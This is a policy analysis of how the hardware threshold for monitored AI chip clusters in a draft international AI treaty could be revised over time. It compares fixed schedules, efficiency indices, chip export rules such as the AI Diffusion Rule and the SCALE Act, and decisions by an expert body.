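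But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They settled on a threshold of sixteen partly because lower ones would be increasingly infeasible, although they mention eight as a possible revision. MIRI concedes that even sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably.

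### Sixteen or sixty-four?

One reader who commented on the draft thought sixteen was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader rounded the H100's 16-bit speed to 10^15 operations per second and assumed that the chips would achieve half of it:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,981 years

Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader concluded that a treaty could allow anything with less effective compute. Suppose the threshold is meant to ensure that an unmonitored cluster would need about 50 years to match a frontier model, and algorithms become ten times as efficient. Matching the model would then take 5 × 10^25 operations, which about 64 H100s could perform in 50 years.

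MIRI replied that the disagreement came largely from the starting point. The reader treated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as safe, while the draft bans anything above 10^24, a limit 500 times lower. MIRI also suggested using the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves both answers, from 1,981 years to about 990 and from 64 H100s to 32.

Both sides want to hold capability constant but disagree about the level. The reader's evidence, that existing models have done no catastrophic harm, is weaker than it looks because a company that offers its model only through an online service can monitor users and add safeguards, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Nobody could do that for an equivalent model trained in secret. A threshold of 64 also wouldn't make enforcement much easier, since it is still in the range where Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle.

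The allowance for better algorithms is a more serious problem. Another commenter objected that algorithms had improved by much more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. At the rates discussed in the previous section, a tenfold gain takes about two years at most. The table shows how soon the allowance would run out. It also shows how soon each cluster could begin a one-year training run that matched the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model, if the run used 8-bit numbers at half the nominal speed.

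| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold gain | Wait with 16 H100s | Wait with 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

Choosing a threshold of 64 instead of 16 brings the date forward by about 15 months at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest. Neither choice comes close to 50 years unless the treaty drastically slows algorithmic progress or keeps lowering the threshold.

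The tenfold allowance would have to cover progress made before the treaty's restrictions on research began, as well as any that continued despite them. It might be a fair allowance for the latter alone, but MIRI expected one to two years to pass before the restrictions began. In that time, efficiency would improve 3- to 9-fold at the slowest rate in the table and 6- to 36-fold at the next slowest.

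A year has now passed, so keeping the reader's full tenfold allowance from today means dividing 64 by a year's progress. That gives 21 H100s at the threefold rate, 11 at sixfold and 4 at 16-fold. Recent training runs also support a lower threshold. Some of the record-setting Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and using that figure instead of 5 × 10^26 in the reader's formula lowers the answer from 64 H100s to 13, or to about 6 at 8-bit speed. So the reasoning that made a threshold of sixteen look too strict in 2025 now makes it look slightly too lenient.

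## Could the threshold fall on a schedule fixed in advance?

If a revision is meant to hold constant what people can train on unmonitored hardware, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. The simplest way to arrange this is to write the full schedule into the treaty, for instance 16 H100-equivalents at first, 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. This schedule divides the threshold by three each year, to match the pace of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes. After two years, even a single B200 chip would exceed the threshold for hardware kept outside a declared facility, and after three years so would a single H100.

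The main attraction of a fixed schedule is that governments bargain only once. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China can veto any later change to the threshold, whereas a scheduled reduction takes effect unless somebody manages to stop it. The members also agree on the numbers before they know whose companies or universities each step will hurt most.

Owners can plan as well. A university about to buy two servers would know how long it could keep them in its own building, and might decide to rent computing instead. Inspectors would know roughly when to expect a wave of new sites and could hire for it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), quotes a statute under which export controls should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". They should also have "the flexibility to be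 adapted", which a fixed schedule mostly gives up.

The steps should fall on calendar dates rather than a set number of years after the treaty takes effect, because algorithms keep improving while governments ratify. They should also be small. With yearly steps, even a schedule based on the right rate is almost three times too loose on the day before each reduction. Quarterly steps would cut that to about 1.3 times, though owners would have to check the rules more often.

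### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose the drafters assume that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of s each year, and it really improves by a factor of g. After y years, the scheduled threshold is too high by a factor of:

**(g / s)^y**

If the result is below one, the threshold is too low. The error compounds, so a modest mistake in the yearly rate puts the threshold far off within a few years. The table tests a schedule that assumes threefold progress against the estimates discussed earlier. The last column gives the size of the training run that would have been needed at the start of the schedule to match what an evader staying just below the scheduled threshold can now train in a week.

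| True yearly gain | Error after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | A week's unmonitored training after 3 years equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.4 times too strict | 2 times too strict | 2.9 times too strict | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 3-fold | none | none | none | 10^22 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 2 times too loose | 4 times too loose | 8 times too loose | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 5 times too loose | 28 times too loose | 152 times too loose | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
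| 60-fold | 20 times too loose | 400 times too loose | 8,000 times too loose | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

At the sixfold rate, the damage is probably tolerable for a while, since the evader's weekly run is still equivalent to less than a tenth of the training the MIRI draft bans. At the sixteenfold rate, a week on less than one H100 produces a model whose training would have broken the ban when the treaty began.

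A wrong schedule is still much better than none. A threshold left at 16 for three years would be 216 times too loose at the sixfold rate and about 4,100 times too loose at the sixteenfold rate. The schedule makes both errors 27 times smaller.

If the drafters instead overestimate progress, the burden falls on hardware owners. If they assume sixfold progress a year and the true rate is threefold, the threshold after three years is 0.07 H100-equivalents when 0.6 would have been enough. Most consumer PCs exceed 0.07, so the treaty would cover home computers for no benefit. A schedule built on sixteenfold progress would reach 0.004 H100-equivalents, about a twenty-fifth of a modest PC. No inspectorate could enforce that threshold, and trying would draw staff away from the clusters that matter.

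I think the drafters should choose a fast rate for only the first step or two, while the treaty still affects just the people who own data-centre chips. The reason for a fast rate is that members can raise a threshold that is too low, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

If the threshold falls too fast, inspectors will eventually be registering home computers without good reason, and governments are unlikely to stay in a treaty that requires this.

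The drafters also have to forecast progress under the treaty, and past rates aren't much of a guide to that. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research slowed progress to, say, 20% a year, a schedule that assumed threefold progress each year would set the threshold about 16 times too low after three years.

### Reviews, default steps and floors

An obvious fix is to set dates for checking the schedule against evidence. How often these reviews are needed depends on how fast the error grows. Suppose the drafters assume threefold progress a year. The error then doubles every year if the true rate is sixfold, and every five months if it is sixteenfold. A review every five years would be nearly useless, and even a yearly one may come too late.

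Reviews also bring back the vote that the schedule was supposed to avoid. The treaty could avoid this by letting each step take effect unless evidence shows that it is unneeded. A member could not then block a step just by withholding agreement. If reviewers found after two years that efficiency had improved only 2.1-fold a year, for example, the threshold would fall to 3.6 H100-equivalents instead of the scheduled 1.8.

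This repair can cancel a reduction that proves excessive, but if progress outruns the schedule, members must agree on an additional cut, and any of them may refuse. So a treaty with default steps should probably schedule reductions at the faster of the plausible rates and slow them if the evidence supports doing so. The drawback is that owners would have to prove a reduction is excessive, in a field where companies keep much of the evidence secret.

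A floor would limit the harm from a bad forecast. For instance, the treaty could say that the threshold stops falling at one H100-equivalent unless members make a new agreement, so that a bad forecast wouldn't bring ordinary PCs under the treaty. But once the threshold reaches the floor, it is fixed again and algorithmic progress weakens it at the full rate, so a schedule with a floor at that level solves the problem for only the treaty's first few years.

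### The chip quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government wrote a dated schedule for AI hardware in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) limited how much AI computing power most of the world could buy. Buyers in 18 partner countries were largely exempt, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. For the countries in between, the rule set quotas in TPP, which convert neatly into H100s:

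| Quota | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved company in one country, total installed | 40,000 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| One country, all other licensed buyers, total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One small buyer without a licence, new chips per year | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

Only the company quota rose on a schedule. It grew by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s each quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that, then levelled off for 2027 at 320,000 advanced chips, a figure that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also gives. To qualify, a company had to accept security standards and regular reporting. A country's quota stayed flat, although its government could get it raised by up to 100% by giving assurances to Washington.

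This schedule loosened, whereas a treaty's hardware threshold would tighten. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives BIS's aim as limiting the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". That is close to keeping buyers a constant distance behind the frontier, which requires the quota to rise as the frontier advances. The company quota tripled in the first year and grew 2.7-fold in the second, somewhat slower than the fourfold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Heim and Koessler report.

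BIS called the quotas a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability. But it declined to set numbers beyond 2027, even though it could rewrite its own rule, because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Instead, it planned yearly reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

Nobody learned whether the quotas were well chosen, because the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule two days before companies had to comply, on 15 May 2025. The first quarter's quota had already lapsed by the compliance date. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objects to the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in a second tier, but not to the pace of the quotas.

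The schedule then kept running without effect. In May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in force although officials had orders to ignore it. By then, an approved company's quota had reached 170,000 H100s on paper. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

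A treaty would be harder to abandon than a rule that one department can suspend by press release, but the episode weakens the claim that a schedule settles the bargain permanently. That schedule offered approved companies more chips every quarter, and a new government still dropped it. A falling threshold would give a reluctant member a new reason to leave each time it dropped.

### The efficiency standard for new ships

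The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has tightened its efficiency requirements for new ships on a schedule for more than a decade. Its Energy Efficiency Design Index scores a new ship's design per unit of capacity and distance, and a lower score is better. The ITF, the OECD's transport forum, says that new ships from 2013 had to score no worse than the average ship built between 1999 and 2009, and that the required improvement was to reach 30% in five-year phases. Decarbonisation Technology (2022) gives the steps as 10% from 2015, then another 10 percentage points every five years until 2025. Owners choose how to meet the target.

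The treaty requires the IMO to review the schedule against the state of technology. At a 2016 review, studies suggested that several types of ship, especially container ships, already met or beat the standard due in 2020. IBIA's *No tightening yet of mandatory energy efficiency standards* reports that the delegates left that phase unchanged but agreed to consider an earlier third phase and a stricter fourth.

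Moving the third phase took several more years. Delegates failed to agree in October 2018 but succeeded at their next session, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO agrees on energy efficiency targets for new ships*. They brought the phase forward from 2025 to 2022 for some ship types and made it stricter for five. The largest container ships now had to improve by 50% instead of 30%, and the next size down by 45%, eBlue Economy reports. The formal text, IMO's *Amendments to MARPOL Annex VI*, followed in November 2020. Shipbuilders had improved efficiency faster than the schedule assumed, partly by designing ships to sail more slowly.

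So the reviews worked, but on a far easier problem than an AI treaty would face. For the largest container ships, the original standard allowed a score of 70% of the old average and the revised one allows 50%, which makes the original 1.4 times too loose. The IMO had years to notice and correct that. A schedule that assumed threefold algorithmic progress a year would be wrong by the same factor within six months if the true rate were sixfold. In the 25 months between the failed session of 2018 and the formal amendment, its error would have grown more than fourfold.

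The IMO also had good data. IMO's *EEDI database* (2024) covers 9,473 ships, and the agency has since begun asking for a short account of the design changes behind each score. AI developers, by contrast, rarely publish even the training compute of their models. Shipowners also had less to lose than chip owners would, because each stricter phase applies only to new ships, while a falling hardware threshold would apply to chips that people had already bought legally.

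### Starting with the largest data centres

A schedule can also help a treaty get started. Scher and colleagues include an optional staged start, which would monitor the largest data centres first and build up to the full agreement. This suits inspectors, who can find large sites much more easily than small ones. It also depends less on forecasting, because the members control how fast they register and inspect sites. They could begin each stage when the previous one was complete, regardless of how much algorithms had improved.

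One drawback is delay. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an arrangement takes, the more likely hardware is to spread and the chip supply chain to lose its bottlenecks. The interim thresholds would also leave large gaps. If the first stage covered only clusters above 10,000 H100s, a cluster just below that size could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. Owners of small clusters would also know that later stages would cover them, and would have time to hide or split up their chips.

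If the threshold were lowered in slow stages, it would also have to end lower than planned, because algorithms would improve in the meantime. If the stages took two years and algorithms improved threefold a year, the last stage would need to bring the threshold to 1.8 H100-equivalents instead of 16.

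## Could the threshold be tied to a reference chip or an efficiency index?

A schedule goes wrong because its drafters have to guess the rate of progress years ahead. Indexing uses a measurement instead. The treaty would name a formula and a published quantity, and the threshold would change whenever that quantity did, much as some pensions rise with consumer prices. Members would bargain over the formula only once. But the obvious quantities to use would move the threshold in the wrong direction.

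### A fixed unit and a moving reference

The MIRI draft states its threshold in H100-equivalents, a fixed unit like horsepower that will keep its value long after NVIDIA stops making the H100. A moving reference, such as "the fastest AI chip on sale", would refer to different chips at different times. A threshold of 16 such chips equaled 16 H100-equivalents when the H100 was the fastest. With Rubin as the fastest, it equals about 65 at 16-bit precision, or about 140 if the treaty measures TPP at 8 bits.

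A rule can also use a reference chip to set a fixed threshold. In 2023 BIS limited the performance density of exported chips (roughly, their processing performance per unit of area) so that buyers couldn't get around its rules by combining many small chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that BIS set the limit at 5.92, just under the 6.04 of NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100 determined the limit, which did not rise with later chips.

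### Three formulas over three years

Suppose a treaty starts at 16 H100-equivalents and then applies one of these formulas:

- **Best chip:** a fixed multiple of the speed of the fastest chip on sale
- **Budget:** whatever hardware $500,000 buys
- **Efficiency:** 16 divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the start

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, which the table uses as the growth in speed per chip. The table keeps the earlier assumption that the cost of a given speed halves every two years, and it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The last column shows the training run needed at the start to match a week of unmonitored training three years later.

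| Formula | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | A week's unmonitored training after 3 years equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip | 26 | 44 | 72 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Budget | 23 | 32 | 45 | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| No change | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Efficiency | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10^22 FLOP |

The best-chip and budget formulas do worse than leaving the threshold alone, because they loosen it while better algorithms are making each chip more useful to an evader. Within three years under the best-chip formula, an evader could take just a week to produce a model whose training would have broken the MIRI draft's ban when the treaty began.

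The budget formula makes sense if the aim is to keep the number of owners covered roughly steady, and the best-chip formula if the aim is to keep the limit at the same number of top-end machines. Only the efficiency formula keeps what people can train below the threshold the same, because it is the only one that accounts for algorithms.

Another problem with the budget formula is that the treaty itself would affect the price of chips. If large training runs became illegal, owners might sell thousands of idle chips. If the price then fell by half, the threshold would jump from 16 to 32 just when inspectors most needed to know where those chips were going. A treaty that restricted chip production could instead cause a shortage, which would raise the price and lower the threshold until it covered small owners.

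### The rolling technical threshold

The most detailed real proposal for indexing a hardware limit concerns American chip exports to China. It comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In August 2025 its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary proposing a "rolling technical threshold". This would let American firms sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China could make at commercial scale.

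Officials had been discussing limits tied to American chips, such as selling China the fourth-best model or one with half the leading performance. Moolenaar's main objection was that such limits rise as fast as American technology does. At 1.65-fold growth a year, a chip with half the leading speed is as fast as the best chip of about 17 months earlier, so a buyer would stay about 17 months behind. A limit tied to China's own chips rises only as Chinese factories improve, and American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow that improvement.

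The letter proposed measuring chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) and memory bandwidth. The intelligence agencies would supply the figures for China in an annual assessment held with medium or high confidence. Moolenaar also wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", in which China buys enough permitted chips to make up for their lower quality. The letter therefore proposed capping China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips combined, at 10% of the American level.

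In April 2026, Moolenaar turned the proposal into a U.S. House bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which specifies most of what the letter left vague. The limit for any one chip would be at most 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be designed by a firm from a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran and a few others), made in China, and in steady production at a volume that meets at least 25% of those countries' annual demand for AI hardware. If the best qualifying chip had a TPP of 12,000, for example, the limit would be at most 13,200, which is below the TPP of an H100.

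The production test prevents a prototype from raising the limit, but it could be hard to pass. According to the letter, the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Even if those were all one model, they would meet 25% of demand only if total demand were 800,000 comparable chips or fewer. A country could also supply its whole market with five designs, each meeting 20% of demand, and none would qualify. In either case, the bill's default is to deny export licences.

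The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would do the measuring. They would have 180 days to publish their metrics, with a secret annex for Congress where necessary, and another 90 days to report on China's hardware. The Secretary would set the first limit within a year of the bill becoming law and revise it at least annually. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), the announcement of the bill by the House Select Committee on China, presents this as a predictable system based on objective measurements. The system would not be fully automatic, because the Secretary could set a limit below 110% and the bill does not require approval of sales that fall under the limit.

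The cap on total computing power became stricter than in the letter. Officials would presume against a licence if the sale would raise the hardware in countries of concern, or available to their firms through remote access, above 5% of the hardware in the United States. This cap does change with the American stock. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year. If the American stock grew that fast, the cap would be 11 times as high after three years.

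A treaty could borrow the SCALE Act's production test and its default for missing evidence, but it would have to reverse the bill's rule on lowering the limit. The bill lets the limit fall from one year to the next only if the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it. A threshold meant to keep up with algorithms needs a rule that lets it fall automatically and requires a justification for raising it instead.

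PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) shows the bill in committee without a vote, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors. Interest in export limits rose sharply in November after a spy scandal forced out NVIDIA's chief executive, but Moolenaar's bill was not among the four that lawmakers were then promoting, which are listed in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

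*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have instead agreed to attach three other bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Legislators evidently found it easier to name a generation of chips than to agree on a formula. The reference would stay fixed for those 18 months, while the best chips would become about twice as fast at 1.65-fold growth a year.

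### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A moving limit on training runs is usually tied to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such a limit would cover, compared with a fixed one. They projected that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

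"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, compared with 23 at the end of 2024. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would instead catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35.

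These counts aren't directly comparable, because those for the fixed thresholds include every model since the beginning, while the count for the moving threshold covers one year at a time. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives a rough comparison:

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 |
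| 2027 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 |

The real gap is probably wider. The forecast relies on a database of notable models that misses more small models than large ones, so it undercounts models far below the frontier. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% ranges, but some were far from the median. In 2021, for example, 19 models came within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the method's median estimate was 9.

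A steady count of covered models appeals to a regulator with a fixed staff, but the count stays steady only because the regulator stops covering models of a size it used to cover. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a run a tenth the size of the current largest would have been the record about 20 months earlier. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the better choice depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier.

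For a treaty against dangerous capabilities, the absolute amount of compute seems more important, and the moving threshold has two other faults. One company could shift it for everyone, since a run ten times larger than any before would exempt every model trained with less compute than the old record. The threshold also rises with spending but doesn't account for better algorithms. With a record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt however capable it was.

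BIS's AI Diffusion Rule contained another moving reference. Besides chip quotas, it set an adjustable compute threshold, initially 10^26 FLOP, for exporting model weights (a trained model's parameters). The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as models with unpublished weights that were less powerful than the best public one, so the effective limit would have risen whenever somebody published a stronger model. This makes sense for export control, because there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one a rival can download, but in a treaty it would let the least cautious developer raise the limit for everyone.

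### An index of algorithmic efficiency

The first proposals to adjust a threshold for efficiency concerned reporting rules for training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, but a developer with better algorithms could have reached the same capability with less compute and avoided reporting. One proposal was to define the threshold as 10^26 FLOP using standard methods, so that a developer whose methods could reach the same capability with less would also have to report.

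That remedy relies on developers to disclose how good their methods are, which someone evading a treaty won't do. A hardware threshold needs one published adjustment that applies to every cluster. A simple version would work like this. Members choose a score on a set of benchmarks, and each year the measuring body finds the smallest training run known to have reached it. If that run took F0 operations at the start and F(y) after y years, the threshold becomes:

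**T(y) = 16 × F(y) / F0**

An efficiency index would rely on erratic records. An index based only on the two Qwen models compared earlier would have cut the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6 in under eight months. The catch-up rates vary so much between benchmark scores that the threshold after a year could be 8 H100-equivalents or 0.0005, depending on which score members had chosen. An index would have to combine many scores, and the result would still depend on how it averaged them.

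Members would also have to decide whether to count distilled models, since an evader might well use one. Including them would make the index fall faster. The benchmarks would need replacing once every new model gets nearly full marks, because the scores would then show little about progress in the abilities that worry the drafters. Statisticians handle a similar problem in price indices by measuring the old and new baskets of goods in the same year and joining the two series. The method would probably work here, but somebody would still have to choose the new benchmarks.

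Delay is a less obvious problem. Suppose the measuring body publishes data that are six months old, and the threshold changes once a year. Just before each change, the threshold reflects the algorithms of 18 months earlier. It is then 5 times too loose if efficiency triples each year, 15 times if it grows sixfold and 64 times if it grows sixteenfold.

This delay can make an index worse at first than a schedule based on a bad forecast. If the true rate of progress is sixfold a year, a schedule that assumes threefold and falls in small steps takes nearly four years to become 15 times too loose. If the true rate is sixteenfold, the same schedule takes two and a half years to become 64 times too loose. The index does better later, because its error depends on the delay and does not keep compounding.

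The measuring body could remove most of the error by projecting the latest measured rate over the delay. If efficiency had been tripling each year, it would divide the threshold by a further 5.2 to cover the 18 months. If progress then sped up to sixfold a year, the threshold would be at most 2.8 times too loose before the next change. A good index therefore includes a small forecast, which the measuring body corrects every year.

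### Secret data and the incentive to distort it

Companies seldom publish the training compute that the formula needs, so the treaty could require them to report it confidentially to the measuring body. That would work for monitored facilities, but elsewhere the body would have to rely on estimates or run its own training tests.

Those who hold the data would also know how the result would affect them. With an index based on the best chip, a manufacturer could raise everyone's threshold by announcing a very fast chip and selling only a few, which is why the SCALE Act's production test is worth copying. Manufacturers have already adapted their specifications to a legal limit. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how early US chip controls depended heavily on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate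 or let buyers adjust after the sale.

An efficiency index gives developers a reason to hide progress. If a company reports matching last year's model with a tenth of the compute, the threshold drops and its own small clusters may come under the treaty. The company can avoid this by keeping quiet or overstating the compute it used, but then the threshold stays too high to catch evaders. Someone who wanted a stricter treaty could tune a small model to the chosen benchmarks, which would make algorithms look more efficient than they are.

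The rolling technical threshold creates a different incentive, because China gets access to better American chips by appearing more capable. But China may still value secrecy more. The journal American Affairs reports that China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders against giving technical information to the media or outside consultants, and that the industry has become harder to study. The SCALE Act handles this by denying licences when no Chinese chip is shown to qualify. A treaty could similarly assume a fast rate of progress for any year in which a major developer or its government failed to report, so that they would no longer benefit from withholding information.

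### Who would do the measuring?

The United States can base its export limits on secret intelligence because it doesn't need China's agreement to them. A treaty's index would need figures that both governments accept, and neither is likely to accept the other's classified estimates. Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would be the natural choice to make the yearly measurement. If the American and Chinese veto over the body's changes also covered that measurement, a veto could block the update, so the index wouldn't be automatic.

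The treaty could let members veto changes to the method but not the measurement itself. Members would then fight over the method, because with the catch-up figures, using the weighted average instead of the median makes the threshold more than three times stricter in the first year. Moolenaar evidently expected this kind of dispute. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives forbids any change to the metrics until two years after the first assessment. After that, the Secretary must give 90 days' notice, and either of two congressional committees can block altering or removing a metric, but not adding one.

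Freezing the method for two years protects it from political pressure, but the method can become outdated in that time. A method fixed in early 2024, before reasoning models appeared, might have measured only pretraining and kept producing precise figures that missed much of the improvement.

### When there are no new models to measure

An efficiency index depends on a steady supply of new models, and a treaty like the MIRI draft is meant to cut off that supply. Once the treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and restricts research, few new records will appear. The smallest known run stays the same, so the formula measures no progress and leaves the threshold unchanged.

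The index would give the same number whether the restrictions worked or researchers carried on in secret, so it would be right only if the restrictions worked. Hidden progress of 20% a year would make the threshold 1.7 times too loose after three years and 6 times too loose after ten. If hidden progress continued at the old rate of threefold a year, the threshold would be 27 times too loose after three years. Monitored runs would still provide some data, but only about approved methods.

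A best-chip index would also stop moving if manufacturers stopped introducing faster chips. That does less harm, because the threshold would then simply stay fixed, whereas an efficiency index that stops moving may falsely assure members that algorithms have stopped improving.

When there are too few new models for a reliable measurement, the treaty could have the threshold keep falling at a preset rate until members agree that progress has slowed. But this fallback would be a schedule and carry the same risks as one. An index would be most useful before the treaty takes effect, while companies are still releasing models and their results are easy to compare. Drafters could leave the opening threshold blank and have the formula set it on the day the treaty takes effect.

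## Could an expert body set the threshold, and on what evidence?

Unlike an efficiency index, a body of experts could keep revising the threshold when few new models appear. It could also use evidence that no formula includes, such as an informant's report or one strange test result. The MIRI draft relies on this kind of judgment by having its Coalition Technical Body decide when a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents no longer fits, though the United States and China could overrule the body.

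### How the MIRI draft would change the number

The draft distinguishes amendments, which change the treaty's purposes or institutions, from technical changes, which include the size of a covered cluster. Amendments need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. A technical change goes through these steps:

1. The Technical Body proposes the change through its head, the Director-General. Any Council member can veto it.
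2. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can put the change into effect immediately. This emergency power covers the size of clusters, the training limits and the boundaries of forbidden research.
3. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.
4. A review conference, open to all the treaty's members, meets every three years to assess how the whole agreement is working.

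The emergency power suits training limits better than hardware thresholds. Inspectors at a declared data centre could stop a training run on the day the limit fell. But governments get 120 days to find and move covered clusters when the treaty begins, and after that they need to update their registers only every 90 days. If the Director-General cut the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 5, the order could lapse before most of the newly covered owners appeared in a register. The order would mainly make the Council take up the question within a month.

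Ordinary progress rarely justifies acting so quickly. Algorithms become about 9% more efficient in thirty days if they improve threefold a year, and about 16% if they improve sixfold. The power is meant for sudden jumps, such as when a new training method cuts the compute needed by a factor of seven. A fixed schedule would not account for such a jump, and an index might not reflect it until the next yearly update.

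The review conference meets too rarely to handle routine revisions. The drafters modeled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference, which meets every five years, but shortened the interval to three because AI changes quickly. They acknowledge in their commentary that even three years may be too long. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, a threshold left unchanged until the first conference would by then be 27 times too loose.

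The commentary also suggests that a real treaty might keep its numbers out of the main text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments could then change the threshold without renegotiating the treaty.

### What the tests would measure

The main technical evidence would come from model tests under Article XIII of the draft. The Technical Body may test any model made in a declared training run, including one that adds training to an older model. Its own officials would run the tests at its facilities or in monitored data centres. The results would help it decide whether to revise the training limits, the cluster size, the monitoring of chips or the limits on research.

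The expert body would know far more about models trained in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, than outside researchers know about commercial ones. It would already have the code, an estimate of the compute and access to the data, and it could ask for copies of the model saved during training. It could therefore compare what models can do with the compute used to train them, and repeat the comparison as methods change.

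These runs are especially useful for setting a hardware threshold because they are about as large as the runs an evader could carry out on a cluster just within the threshold. The times below assume 8-bit numbers and chips achieving half their nominal speed, as in the draft.

| Size of the tested run | Time for the same run on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days |
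| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 220 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

Suppose the testers are looking for the ability to carry out AI research without human help. In the treaty's first year, even models trained with 10^24 FLOP lack it. In the third year, a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP has it. Someone who knew the method could repeat that run on sixteen unmonitored H100s in 220 days. To turn the test result into a threshold, the body has to decide how long an evader should need:

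**T = F / (r × t)**

Here F is the smallest run known to produce the dangerous ability, r is the useful speed of one H100 (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on the draft's assumptions), and t is the time the evader should need. If t is two years, the threshold is 4.8 H100-equivalents.

This calculation is based on a particular danger rather than on average progress, which is what an efficiency index measures. If algorithms became three times as efficient but every model in the band remained harmless, the body could leave the threshold unchanged and avoid burdening the owners of small clusters. It could also lower the threshold if a dangerous ability appeared unexpectedly early, even if average efficiency had barely changed.

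The body should act before F is known exactly, since an evader might already have repeated the run by the time testers confirmed the result. It would have to watch for partial success and leave a margin. Article XIII contains no formula for the size of that margin, so the body would have to use its judgment.

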